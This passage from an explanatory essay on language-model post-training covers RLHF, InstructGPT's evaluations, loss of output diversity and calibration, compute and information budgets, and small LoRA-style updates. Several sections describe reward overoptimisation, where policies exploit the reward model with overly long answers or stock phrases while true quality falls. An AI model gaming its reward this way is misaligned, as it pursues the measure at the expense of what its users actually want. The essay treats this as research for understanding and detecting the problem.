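Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Stiennon and colleagues' overoptimised summaries, which shared stock phrases, are an extreme case of similarity across prompts. The loss of variety can carry over to people's own work, since the same paper cites a study in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with less distinct ideas.

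The training objective accounts for some of this. With InstructGPT's KL penalty of 0.02, as calculated earlier, a reward only 0.1 higher multiplies an answer's relative odds by about 150 under the optimal policy. Yet that gap means labellers would prefer the answer only 52.5% of the time. A KL penalty prevents complete collapse in theory, as Korbak and colleagues say, but one this small still allows near-collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues, in a 2026 result cited in the same review, go further and argue that the usual KL-penalised objective has a single type of answer as its target by construction.

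Variety can also shrink when two answers earn equal rewards. If the policy already writes one of them more often, that answer gets more of the updates and becomes more common still. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to this feedback loop and proposes correcting it by dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability.

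Like reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning reduces variety. *PRISM* (2026) notes this, and adds that putting more solutions in the training data doesn't help if the model still settles on one of them. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that chat templates also contribute to the loss. According to work cited in the 2026 review, raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, cannot recover the variety that training has removed.

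Preference tuning makes a model's answers more alike overall, but a base model's answers differ partly because many of them are bad. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measured variety among high-quality answers and found more of it in preference-tuned models. A tuned model may therefore offer more choice to someone who wants several usable ideas.

Most remedies for lost variety add something to the reward. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) lists bonuses for unlikely answers, for answers with different meanings and for answers that share few words. The last could teach a model to reword the same solution. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead conditions training on different "modes", aiming for answers that are good and distinct. Among older remedies, directly rewarding randomness can make training unstable, and a stronger KL penalty limits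 how much the reward can improve, according to *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026).

### Worse calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are correct. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that its calibration was noticeably worse after RLHF. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same pattern more generally, with preference-trained models putting nearly all their probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

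We'd expect this from the change of objective. Suppose that in a set of questions, option A is right 60% of the time, option B is right 40% of the time, and nothing in a question indicates which is right. Next-token training has its lowest loss when the model gives A a probability of 60%. But if a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a policy that picks A 60% of the time averages 0.52, while one that always picks A averages 0.60. Reward training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

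This loss seems fairly easy to reverse. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* reports that further fine-tuning aimed at calibration restored it without hurting performance. InstructGPT's results suggest that mixing pretraining text into the training can prevent some of the one-sidedness. On the pronoun test described earlier, where an even split scores 1 bit, GPT-3 averaged 0.74, plain PPO 0.62 and PPO-ptx 0.74. But when the prompt asked for respectful language, PPO-ptx fell to 0.70 while GPT-3 rose to 0.80.

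### When to stop

The reward usually keeps rising after quality has peaked, so it is a poor guide on its own to when to stop. Plotting it against KL divergence is more useful because the plot shows how far the policy has moved for each gain. A developer can also estimate a rough limit before any reinforcement learning. The reward model picks the best of, for example, 4, 16 and 64 answers, people rate its picks, and the limit is the average reward at which their ratings stop improving. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-n and PPO answers were of similar quality at the same average reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments PPO peaked somewhat higher, so this limit may be a little cautious.

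Another warning can come from using several reward models, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) suggests as a way to estimate uncertainty. If their scores for the policy's answers begin to diverge, the policy is probably producing text that the human comparisons didn't cover. This check misses errors that all the models share.

Growing answer length is an early symptom of overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Human ratings can hide the problem when judges also like longer answers, so Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate how often people would prefer each policy's summaries to human-written ones of the same length. This adjustment lowered the win rates by about 5 points, leaving the largest policy at about 65%.

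The most direct check is to have people rate new answers from the current policy. OpenAI chose its final InstructGPT models this way, taking the versions labellers rated highest. But labellers rated only answers to customers' prompts, and they liked plain PPO about as much as PPO-ptx. They would not have noticed a 13-point drop in translation, so developers also need tests on tasks outside the training.

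Loss of variety needs its own test. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that reward can rise and KL divergence can level off while a policy collapses onto a few good answers, because each answer still looks fine when judged alone. Sampling the same prompt many times and comparing the answers will reveal the collapse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also recommends safety tests, calibration checks and prompts written to provoke failures.

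## How much better the answers became

OpenAI judged InstructGPT mainly by asking labellers which answers they preferred. By that measure it was far better than GPT-3. Its results for truthfulness and toxicity were more mixed, and it showed no improvement on bias.

### How OpenAI ran the comparison

The test prompts came from OpenAI customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Ouyang and colleagues reported each model's win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which they chose because its performance was near the middle of the group. A model as good as the SFT model would score 50%. For borderline cases, OpenAI advised labellers to pick the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

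These prompts gave InstructGPT an advantage because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. So the researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

Held-out labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did. So InstructGPT had not just learned the particular tastes of the people who trained it. But OpenAI found both groups through the same two companies, and the wider public might have judged differently.

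### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

GPT-3 did worst when it received only the customer's prompt. It did better with the instruction-following prefix that the team had searched for. The SFT model did better still, and the PPO models, trained with or without pretraining text, did best.

The researchers also compared the full-size InstructGPT directly with several other models, all built on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The margins are 95% confidence intervals:

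| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate | Odds | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | 5.7 to 1 | About 300 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% | 3.8 to 1 | About 230 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% | 3.5 to 1 | About 220 |
| SFT model | 73 ± 2% | 2.8 to 1 | About 175 |
| GPT-3 with the prefix | 71 ± 4% | 2.4 to 1 | About 155 |

Elo is the rating system used in chess. It converts a win rate $p$ into a gap in points:

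$$D = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The prefix cut InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 from about 300 points to about 155, so a good prompt recovered roughly half of the improvement on this scale. That fits the idea that GPT-3 could already do much of what customers wanted. The other half could come from abilities that no prompt brings out, or from the limits of that one prefix.

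FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks, such as classification and question answering, with written instructions added. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 900,000 examples from each. Labellers rated both models about level with the prefixed GPT-3 and below the SFT model, which was trained on only about 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues point out that customers asked for classification and question answering much less often than for open-ended writing and brainstorming. They also suspect that public datasets cover too narrow a range of requests. InstructGPT also had the advantage of training on prompts from the same service as the test prompts, so the result mainly shows how well each dataset suited OpenAI's customers.

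An Elo gap is a convenient way to read a single comparison, but these results show that gaps from different comparisons don't reliably add up. Labellers preferred the SFT model to the T0 model about 73% of the time, and they preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model about as often. If the gaps added up, InstructGPT would have beaten the T0 model about 88% of the time, but it won only 79%. Against the FLAN model, the same calculation predicts 87%, but InstructGPT won 78%.

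### A small model against a large one

The best-known result is that raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times its size. They still preferred the small model's answers when GPT-3 had the prefix. For these customers' prompts, then, feedback improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

A model can win such a contest without being more capable. Suppose the small model always attempts the task, while the large one attempts it only 40% of the time but then gives the better answer in four cases out of five. Labellers would choose the small model whenever the large one doesn't attempt the task, and in a fifth of the remaining cases, so the small model's win rate would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 68%. These numbers are made up, but GPT-3 often did fail to attempt the task, as with the frog story.

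Benchmarks give a better idea of what each model could do. In these tests, the prompt included solved examples, so even GPT-3 had a clear indication of the task:

| Test | 1.3B GPT-3 | 1.3B InstructGPT | 175B GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, sensible continuations (% correct) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 |
| Winograd schemas, what a pronoun refers to (% correct) | 58.7 | 64.4 | 79.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0, questions on a passage (F1) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
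| DROP, counting and arithmetic on a passage (F1) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

The small InstructGPT scored 11 to 23 points below the large GPT-3 on every test in the table. It scored about the same as the small GPT-3 or worse on most of them. Its only sizeable gain over the small GPT-3 was six more correct answers on Winograd, which has just 104 questions.

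These tests measure reading, common sense and translation more directly than stored facts. But Brown and colleagues had found that larger versions of GPT-3 answered more trivia questions correctly, and a few months of feedback on stories and lists of ideas would hardly have closed that gap. On this evidence, feedback had not made the small model as capable as the large one.

### Invented facts

Ouyang and colleagues use the term "closed-domain" for tasks, such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. On these tasks, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

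Plain supervised fine-tuning did better than either. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a post from January 2022, lists results for all three kinds of model, combined across model sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain answers with invented facts | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

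The post's figure for InstructGPT is a little lower than the paper's 21%, but both are more than twice the SFT model's rate. So training on demonstrations produced the whole reduction in invented facts, and reinforcement learning then reversed part of it.

One likely reason is that the demonstrations were short, and a model that writes less has fewer chances to invent something, such as the quantities that InstructGPT added to the zucchini recipe. Putting helpfulness above truthfulness during training may also have rewarded extra detail even when it was wrong. Labellers still preferred the full-size InstructGPT to the SFT model nearly three times out of four, so the inventions evidently did not outweigh its other improvements.

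InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3 and was less likely to miss the task altogether. OpenAI found no significant reduction in sexual or violent content or in the denigration of protected groups, but both models rarely produced such content.

### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 short questions that invite a popular but false answer, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to these questions "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but in their results section they call the improvement "small but significant".

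The two descriptions are easier to reconcile once we see how much the scores depend on the prompt. The figures below are the percentages of answers from the full-size models that were both truthful and informative, according to models trained to grade them:

| Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six sample questions and answers | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
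| An instruction to avoid myths | 22.6 | 25.7 | 38.2 | 49.4 |
| Both | 24.2 | 20.6 | 58.8 | 31.5 |

InstructGPT averages 49.9% across the three prompts, about twice GPT-3's 24.0%, but its lead ranges from 7 to 44 points depending on the prompt. The phrase "small but significant" refers to human ratings of the answers, in which the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The test's designers had selected some questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, but when the researchers left those out, the gain shrank by only a couple of points.

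The instruction also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, so an answer could be truthful without being useful. With both the instruction and the sample questions, 94% of the plain PPO model's answers were truthful, but only 59% were also informative.

Supervised fine-tuning made invented facts less common but hardly reduced these misconceptions. The SFT model scored within about 4 points of GPT-3 on every prompt, so nearly all the improvement came with reinforcement learning.

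### Toxicity and bias

The researchers measured toxicity by giving the models the openings of 5,000 sentences, many of them rude or offensive, and scoring the continuations with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. With no instruction, the full-size InstructGPT and GPT-3 had almost the same average score, 0.234 and 0.231. With an instruction to be polite and respectful, InstructGPT's score fell to 0.196, while GPT-3's barely changed, at 0.233. The SFT model scored 0.199 with the same instruction, so most of the reduction came from supervised fine-tuning.

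When the instruction was to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT's toxicity score rose to 0.400, compared with 0.285 for GPT-3. The 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reached 0.512, about twice the score of GPT-3 at the same size. Feedback had made the model follow instructions more closely, and whether this made it less toxic depended on what the user asked for.

Human raters judged the SFT model's continuations the least toxic, but also the least natural, and liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues think the model may have written very short or broken text. If so, its low toxicity score is not much of an improvement.

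The researchers measured bias with the pronoun test described earlier and with CrowS-Pairs, a similar set of 1,508 sentence pairs that differ in the group they refer to. On CrowS-Pairs, where an even split again scores 1, GPT-3 and InstructGPT both scored 0.41. With the instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT fell to 0.24 and GPT-3 to 0.36. One weakness of this measure is that a model that always chose the less stereotyped sentence would score as badly as one that always chose the stereotype. The researchers found no clear pattern in the direction of the preferences, only that they were stronger in the instructed models.

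### Mistakes that remained

InstructGPT tended to accept false premises. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, though it added that no hard scientific evidence supported them. The researchers think few training prompts contained a false premise, so the model had little chance to learn to question one.

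It also struggled with requests that combined several constraints, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, and with writing summaries of an exact number of sentences.

InstructGPT could follow requests in other languages even though more than 96% of its training data was in English, but it often replied in English. When the researchers asked in Swedish for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote unrelated writing exercises in Swedish. InstructGPT wrote the story in English, except that it called the frog by its Swedish name, "groda".

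### Summaries of Reddit posts

Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 makes feedback look especially powerful, because GPT-3 had no training in the task. Stiennon and colleagues ran a harder test in the earlier summarisation project, comparing models trained with feedback to models fine-tuned on human-written summaries of the same kind of post.

People preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, the figure was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model did better than the small one. Labellers gave 45% of its summaries 7 out of 7, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries. The largest improvement was in coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary included. Differences in length explained about a third of the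 gap between the feedback and supervised 6.7-billion-parameter models.

The researchers then tried the Reddit-trained models on news articles, without any further training:

| Source of the news summary | Average rating out of 7 | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B, supervised on Reddit | 4.41 | 127 |
| 6.7B, pretrained only, with examples in the prompt | 4.60 | 142 |
| 6.7B, feedback on Reddit | 5.25 | 175 |
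| 6.7B, supervised on news | 5.40 | 300 |
| Human-written highlights | 5.54 | 314 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

Supervised training on Reddit posts didn't improve the model's summaries of news articles, but training with human feedback on summaries of Reddit posts made them almost as good as those of a model trained on news summaries. The model trained with feedback had apparently learned something about good summaries in general, while the supervised model had learned to imitate how Reddit users write.

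The labellers gave their highest ratings to the method in the last row, which uses the article's opening as the summary and needs no model. Their choices were mostly reasonable, and the human-written highlights were easy to beat. The researchers checked 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred the opening to the highlights. In 13 of them, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they included information that the article did not.

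This is also a problem for the main comparison. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, while the feedback models also benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained labellers. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have the labellers spend as long writing good summaries to train a supervised model. Some of the feedback models' advantage may therefore have come from better human data rather than from comparisons and reinforcement learning.

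### Gains at each stage of a newer recipe

Open models make it possible to see what each stage of a current recipe adds. *Olmo 3* reports scores for its 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, version 3.1, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training with DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks where a program can check the answer:

| Test | After SFT | Change with DPO | Change with reinforcement learning | Final score |
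|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat, adjusted for length) | 42.2 | +27.5 | −9.9 | 59.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 74.4 | +12.2 | +6.8 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition maths) | 8.2 | +15.1 | +34.6 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | +14.2 | +5.1 | 54.7 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 29.7 | +6.6 | +3.4 | 39.7 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 79.0 | +2.9 | −1.0 | 80.9 |
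| PopQA (factual questions) | 23.7 | +4.8 | −3.5 | 25.0 |
| Safety | 92.1 | −3.2 | +0.6 | 89.5 |

Preference training produced all of the improvement in chat, and the final stage, reinforcement learning, reversed about a third of it. Reinforcement learning raised scores most on AIME, where each problem has a single correct answer that a program can check. Scores on the two knowledge tests each rose by less than 2 points overall. The 7-billion-parameter model shows the same broad pattern. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 21.8 to 43.3 with preference training, then fell to 40.9 with reinforcement learning, while its AIME 2025 score rose from 7.2 to 20.4 and then to 32.5.

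The gain from supervised fine-tuning is harder to isolate, because the Olmo team tests its base models with a different set of benchmarks. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored 76.2 on MMLU, so fine-tuning probably added little there. The SFT column also reflects more than ordinary chat training because, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the Instruct model's fine-tuning starts from a model that the team had already fine-tuned on long reasoning.

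The drop in chat scores may be a side effect of what the last stage rewards. When the team trained a reasoning model only to follow precise instructions, its instruction-following score rose but its AlpacaEval score fell. Adding other tasks, including chat, with the chat answers scored by a judging model, prevented this trade-off in that experiment.

How much credit a stage gets also depends on its place in the sequence. The Olmo team tested this on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, averaging ten benchmarks, with one run of each version:

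| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average score by 1.8 points when it came straight after SFT and by 1.4 points when it came after DPO, so the gains from the two stages overlap slightly. The averages don't show that the stages helped with different tasks. On IFEval, another test of following precise instructions, DPO lowered the score from 77.9 to 75.9, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 82.3.

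Other developers order the stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the checkpoints for Apertus 1.5, an open 8-billion-parameter model whose developers put reinforcement learning before DPO and finished with a separate alignment stage. A table like Olmo's for that model would probably show different gains from each stage, even if the final scores were the same.

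## How small the training was in compute, labels and information

OpenAI trained GPT-3 further, using about a sixtieth of the compute that its original training took. Labellers preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The labellers' rankings used in this training contained less information than a typical photo file.

### The computing budget

A petaflop/s-day is the work done in one day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Ouyang and colleagues give these figures for their largest models:

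| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT, 16 passes | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO-ptx (InstructGPT) | 60 | 1.6% |

The first figure matches a rule-of-thumb estimate. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, 2 to make the prediction and 4 to work out how to adjust the parameter. For 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that comes to 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days.

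The same rule gives 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning if every example counts as 2,000 tokens. The average example had only about 450 tokens, which would have required about 1.1 petaflop/s-days in total. OpenAI may have padded short examples to full length or assumed full length in its estimate.

Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days for PPO-ptx probably went to processing the roughly 2 million pretraining examples that OpenAI mixed into the run. Those examples would take 50 petaflop/s-days at 2,000 tokens each, or 51 at GPT-3's full context length of 2,048. That would leave 9 or 10 for the reinforcement learning itself, about a quarter of 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

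Counting the reinforcement learning compute separately gives a similar answer. For each token, generating it with the policy takes 2 operations per parameter, running the fixed starting model to compute the KL penalty takes another 2, and training the policy on it takes 6. If every episode counts as 2,000 tokens, this comes to 10.4 petaflop/s-days. The reward model and value function add about 0.4, because they are much smaller. Training the reward model beforehand would have taken no more than about 0.25.

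Labellers liked plain PPO about as much as PPO-ptx, so OpenAI could have achieved nearly all of the improvement in labellers' ratings with about 10 petaflop/s-days of reinforcement learning, plus less than 1 for the supervised fine-tuning before it.

These figures leave out exploratory runs. Ouyang and colleagues say the whole project, including experiments and data collection, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they don't give a total. They conclude that improving existing models was a better investment at the time than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks.

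More fine-tuning would not have been enough by itself, because the choice of examples mattered more than the amount of training. Labellers preferred the SFT model to OpenAI's FLAN and T0 models, although training each of those on its examples at full length would take about 22 petaflop/s-days, more than four times the SFT model's budget. The FLAN model's reward score had stopped rising after the first 400,000 examples.

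### What the labellers supplied

The labellers' work was also small compared with pretraining. Even if each of the 33,207 rankings took half an hour, 40 people working full time could have finished them in about ten weeks.

We can put an upper limit on the information in those rankings. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A ranking of $K$ answers without ties can come out in $K!$ different orders, so it holds at most $\log_2 K!$ bits. Four answers have 24 possible orders, or 4.6 bits, and nine have 362,880, or 18.5 bits. (The 36 pairs in a ranking of nine don't give 36 bits, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C.)

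The whole set of rankings would hold at most 613,000 bits, or about 77 kilobytes, if every ranking had nine answers, and 19 kilobytes if every ranking had four. Counting ties as separate outcomes raises the nine-answer figure to about 94 kilobytes. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 3 million times as much.

The amount of useful information was even smaller, because labellers often disagreed. If each labeller picks the more popular of two answers 84% of the time, as in the earlier example, one comparison gives only about 0.37 bits of information on which answer is more popular.

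The demonstrations contain far more text, with about 555,000 tokens of answers in the training set, or roughly 2 megabytes. But GPT-3 could already predict much of that text, and only the unpredictable part is new information. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman's article for Thinking Machines Lab, puts a language model's usual loss at about 1 bit per token. GPT-3's result on the Penn Treebank works out to about 3 bits per token. At those rates, the demonstrations hold roughly 70 to 210 kilobytes of new information, which is between about one and a few times the upper limit for the rankings. Much of that information would be the labellers' particular choice of words. GPT-3 had trained on about 540,000 tokens of ordinary text for every token in the demonstrations.

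These counts leave out some of what OpenAI supplied. The prompts used for reinforcement learning contained about 5 million tokens. OpenAI didn't train the policy to predict them, but they determined which kinds of request it was trained on. The counts also leave out the researchers' many choices, such as what to tell the labellers and when to stop training.

Still, 77 kilobytes is about 13,000 words of plain text, which is far too little to teach a model French, programming and history. The rankings could only have shown which of GPT-3's possible behaviours people preferred.

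This argument has two gaps. The first is that the reward model started as a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public language tasks. Its scores could therefore reflect facts that no labeller supplied, and the policy could learn from them.

The second gap is that a short description can define a skill that takes a great deal of practice to learn. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet DeepMind's programs became superhuman players by practising under those rules. A small amount of information therefore doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. For InstructGPT, the small computing budget helps to close this gap, because about eight attempts at each prompt is very little practice. (The next section returns to the question with measurements based on program length.)

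### One new number per episode

There is also an upper bound on how much information the policy received during reinforcement learning, because each episode in OpenAI's training gave it only one score. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model learns from every token of the written answer.

Thinking Machines Lab makes this precise for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO. In the simplest version, the update from one episode, $G$, is the advantage times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. That gradient depends only on the policy and the answer it happened to write. Given the history of training, it carries no new information about which answers earn high rewards. Only the advantage does, and so:

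$$I(G;\, R \mid \text{history}) \;\le\; H(\text{Adv}) \;\le\; \log_2 B$$

Here $I$ is the information that the update gives about the reward function $R$, $H$ is the entropy of the advantage (how unpredictable it is, in bits), and $B$ is the number of values the advantage can take. If an answer is simply right or wrong, $B$ is 2 and an episode gives at most 1 bit, which it can reach only if the policy succeeds half the time. The limit is 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10%, 0.08 bits at 1%, and 0 bits if the policy never succeeds.

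PPO computes a separate advantage for each token, but this doesn't change the count much. The reward model's score is still the only new number in each episode, because the KL penalty and the value function's predictions depend only on things the program already has. If InstructGPT's reward model could usefully distinguish 16 levels of quality, each episode would provide at most 4 bits, and the whole run at most about 128 kilobytes. These bits are information about the reward model, and the limit on how much the rankings contributed to that model still applies.

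The argument doesn't apply to all reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a system could learn much more from each episode if it also learned to predict its surroundings.

### Training a small add-on

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a small number of weights should have room for it. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them:

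$$W' = W + \gamma B A$$

$W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, $\gamma$ is a fixed scale, and $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices that training adjusts. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries. At rank 1, the smallest setting, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers.

Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the GSM8K and MATH problems. It started from the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 and rewarded correct final answers. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so the lab tried a range of rates for each method.

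Rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, within the measurement noise. It trained about 3 million parameters, or 0.04% of the model. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which provided at most 320,000 bits of information, so even a rank-1 LoRA had more than enough capacity to store it.

The researchers chose Llama because the pretraining data for recent Qwen models included material that improves their maths, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning added. They did use a Qwen model for a larger test, training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on a harder set called DeepMath. Adapters of different sizes and full training improved at almost the same pace, and did similarly well on AIME problems that were not in the training data. In both cases the model's answers grew longer as it learned to backtrack and check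 its work. (The researchers capped answers at 8,192 tokens, so this doesn't cover the longest reasoning.)

Supervised fine-tuning needed more adapter capacity. On Tülu 3's instruction data and a set of reasoning examples, the smaller adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and those with lower rank fell behind sooner. We'd expect this if the adapters were running out of capacity to store details of the written answers.

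An adapter needs enough trained parameters, but their placement also matters, and adding more can make training fail. An adapter on the attention layers alone did worse than one on the feed-forward layers with almost the same number of parameters. *Structure Over Scale* also reports that with GRPO and moderate batch sizes, increasing the rank past a certain point made the policy collapse and not recover.

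DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on about 5.3 million episodes. At 1 bit of information per episode, that comes to less than 700 kilobytes. Thinking Machines Lab predicted that a small LoRA could reproduce the model's results, but did not test this.

### Thirteen trained parameters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) cut the number of trainable parameters much further. LoRA can't go below rank 1, which still means millions of parameters in a model of this size. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the main directions in which each weight matrix already acts, then adjusts the matrix along a few of them using fixed random patterns multiplied by a handful of trainable numbers. Many matrices can share the same numbers, so the total can be as low as one.

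Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the 7,500 problems in GSM8K, making three passes with four attempts per problem. An answer earned a reward only if it exactly matched the correct one. According to the text of their paper, accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The model made about 90,000 attempts in training, and each reward carried at most one bit, so the 13 parameters kept at most a fraction of 1% of the information that the rewards could have provided.

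The 15-point gain from training 13 parameters is uncertain, because the paper gives two baselines for the same model. One table lists the model's GSM8K accuracy before training as 88.2%, which would make the gain less than 4 points. That table takes its baseline and full-training scores from earlier work by other researchers, and its small-update runs used a harder training set. Differences in prompts or in how answers were marked could explain part of the gap between the baselines. If the lower baseline came partly from answers in the wrong format, some of the 15-point gain came from learning the format.

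The rest of that table is better evidence, since the other tests had more room for improvement:

| Parameters trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

On average, training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 gave 87%. Smaller models needed larger updates. In the 3-billion-parameter version, training 16 parameters gave only 29% of the full gain.

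Supervised fine-tuning did much worse with so few parameters. It rose from the 76% baseline to 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution mixes relevant details with irrelevant ones, such as its exact wording, and the model has to store both. In reinforcement learning, features that don't affect the reward vary at random between attempts and tend to cancel out. The researchers note that the result might differ if the model trained on solutions it had written itself.

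All this fits the idea that training selects abilities the model already has, since 26 bytes can't contain a method for solving competition problems. But it is limited evidence about InstructGPT, because the reward here was for correct answers to maths problems, and human preferences may take more space to store. The starting model had also already been instruction-tuned, so the 13 parameters came on top of the kind of training that OpenAI gave GPT-3.

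A less prepared model seems to need more trained parameters. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a maths-focused model without the Instruct label, training 196 parameters gave 29% of the full gain and training 392 gave 70%. Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen models needed fewer parameters than Llama models at every scale on GSM8K, and mention that Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems. If so, the update may have partly brought back solutions the model had practised.

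### What ordinary training changes

Adapters show how small an update can be, but updates can also be small when training is free to adjust every weight. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training with seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. In all ten models, only 5% to 30% of the parameters changed, and the rest stayed effectively the same. The changes were spread through nearly all the weight matrices. Runs with different data, random seeds or even algorithms tended to change the same weights more often than chance would predict.

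*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same range, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only about 5% to 15% of the weights unchanged. Its models include chat models from the Tülu 3 series, so the pattern isn't limited to maths. Its experiments are therefore somewhat closer to InstructGPT than the adapter experiments are.

Some of the sparsity may come from rounding. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so a change of less than about 0.2% in a weight can disappear. Reinforcement learning usually makes small updates, and many weights that count as unchanged may have received updates too small to be stored.

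A sparse update can still be large. Five per cent of an 8-billion-parameter model is 400 million weights, more than a hundred times as many as a rank-1 LoRA trains. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates were nearly full-rank, so no small LoRA could copy them exactly. This doesn't contradict Thinking Machines Lab's results. Many different changes to the weights probably produce similar behaviour, and ordinary training isn't designed to find the smallest.

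### Is one bit per episode enough?

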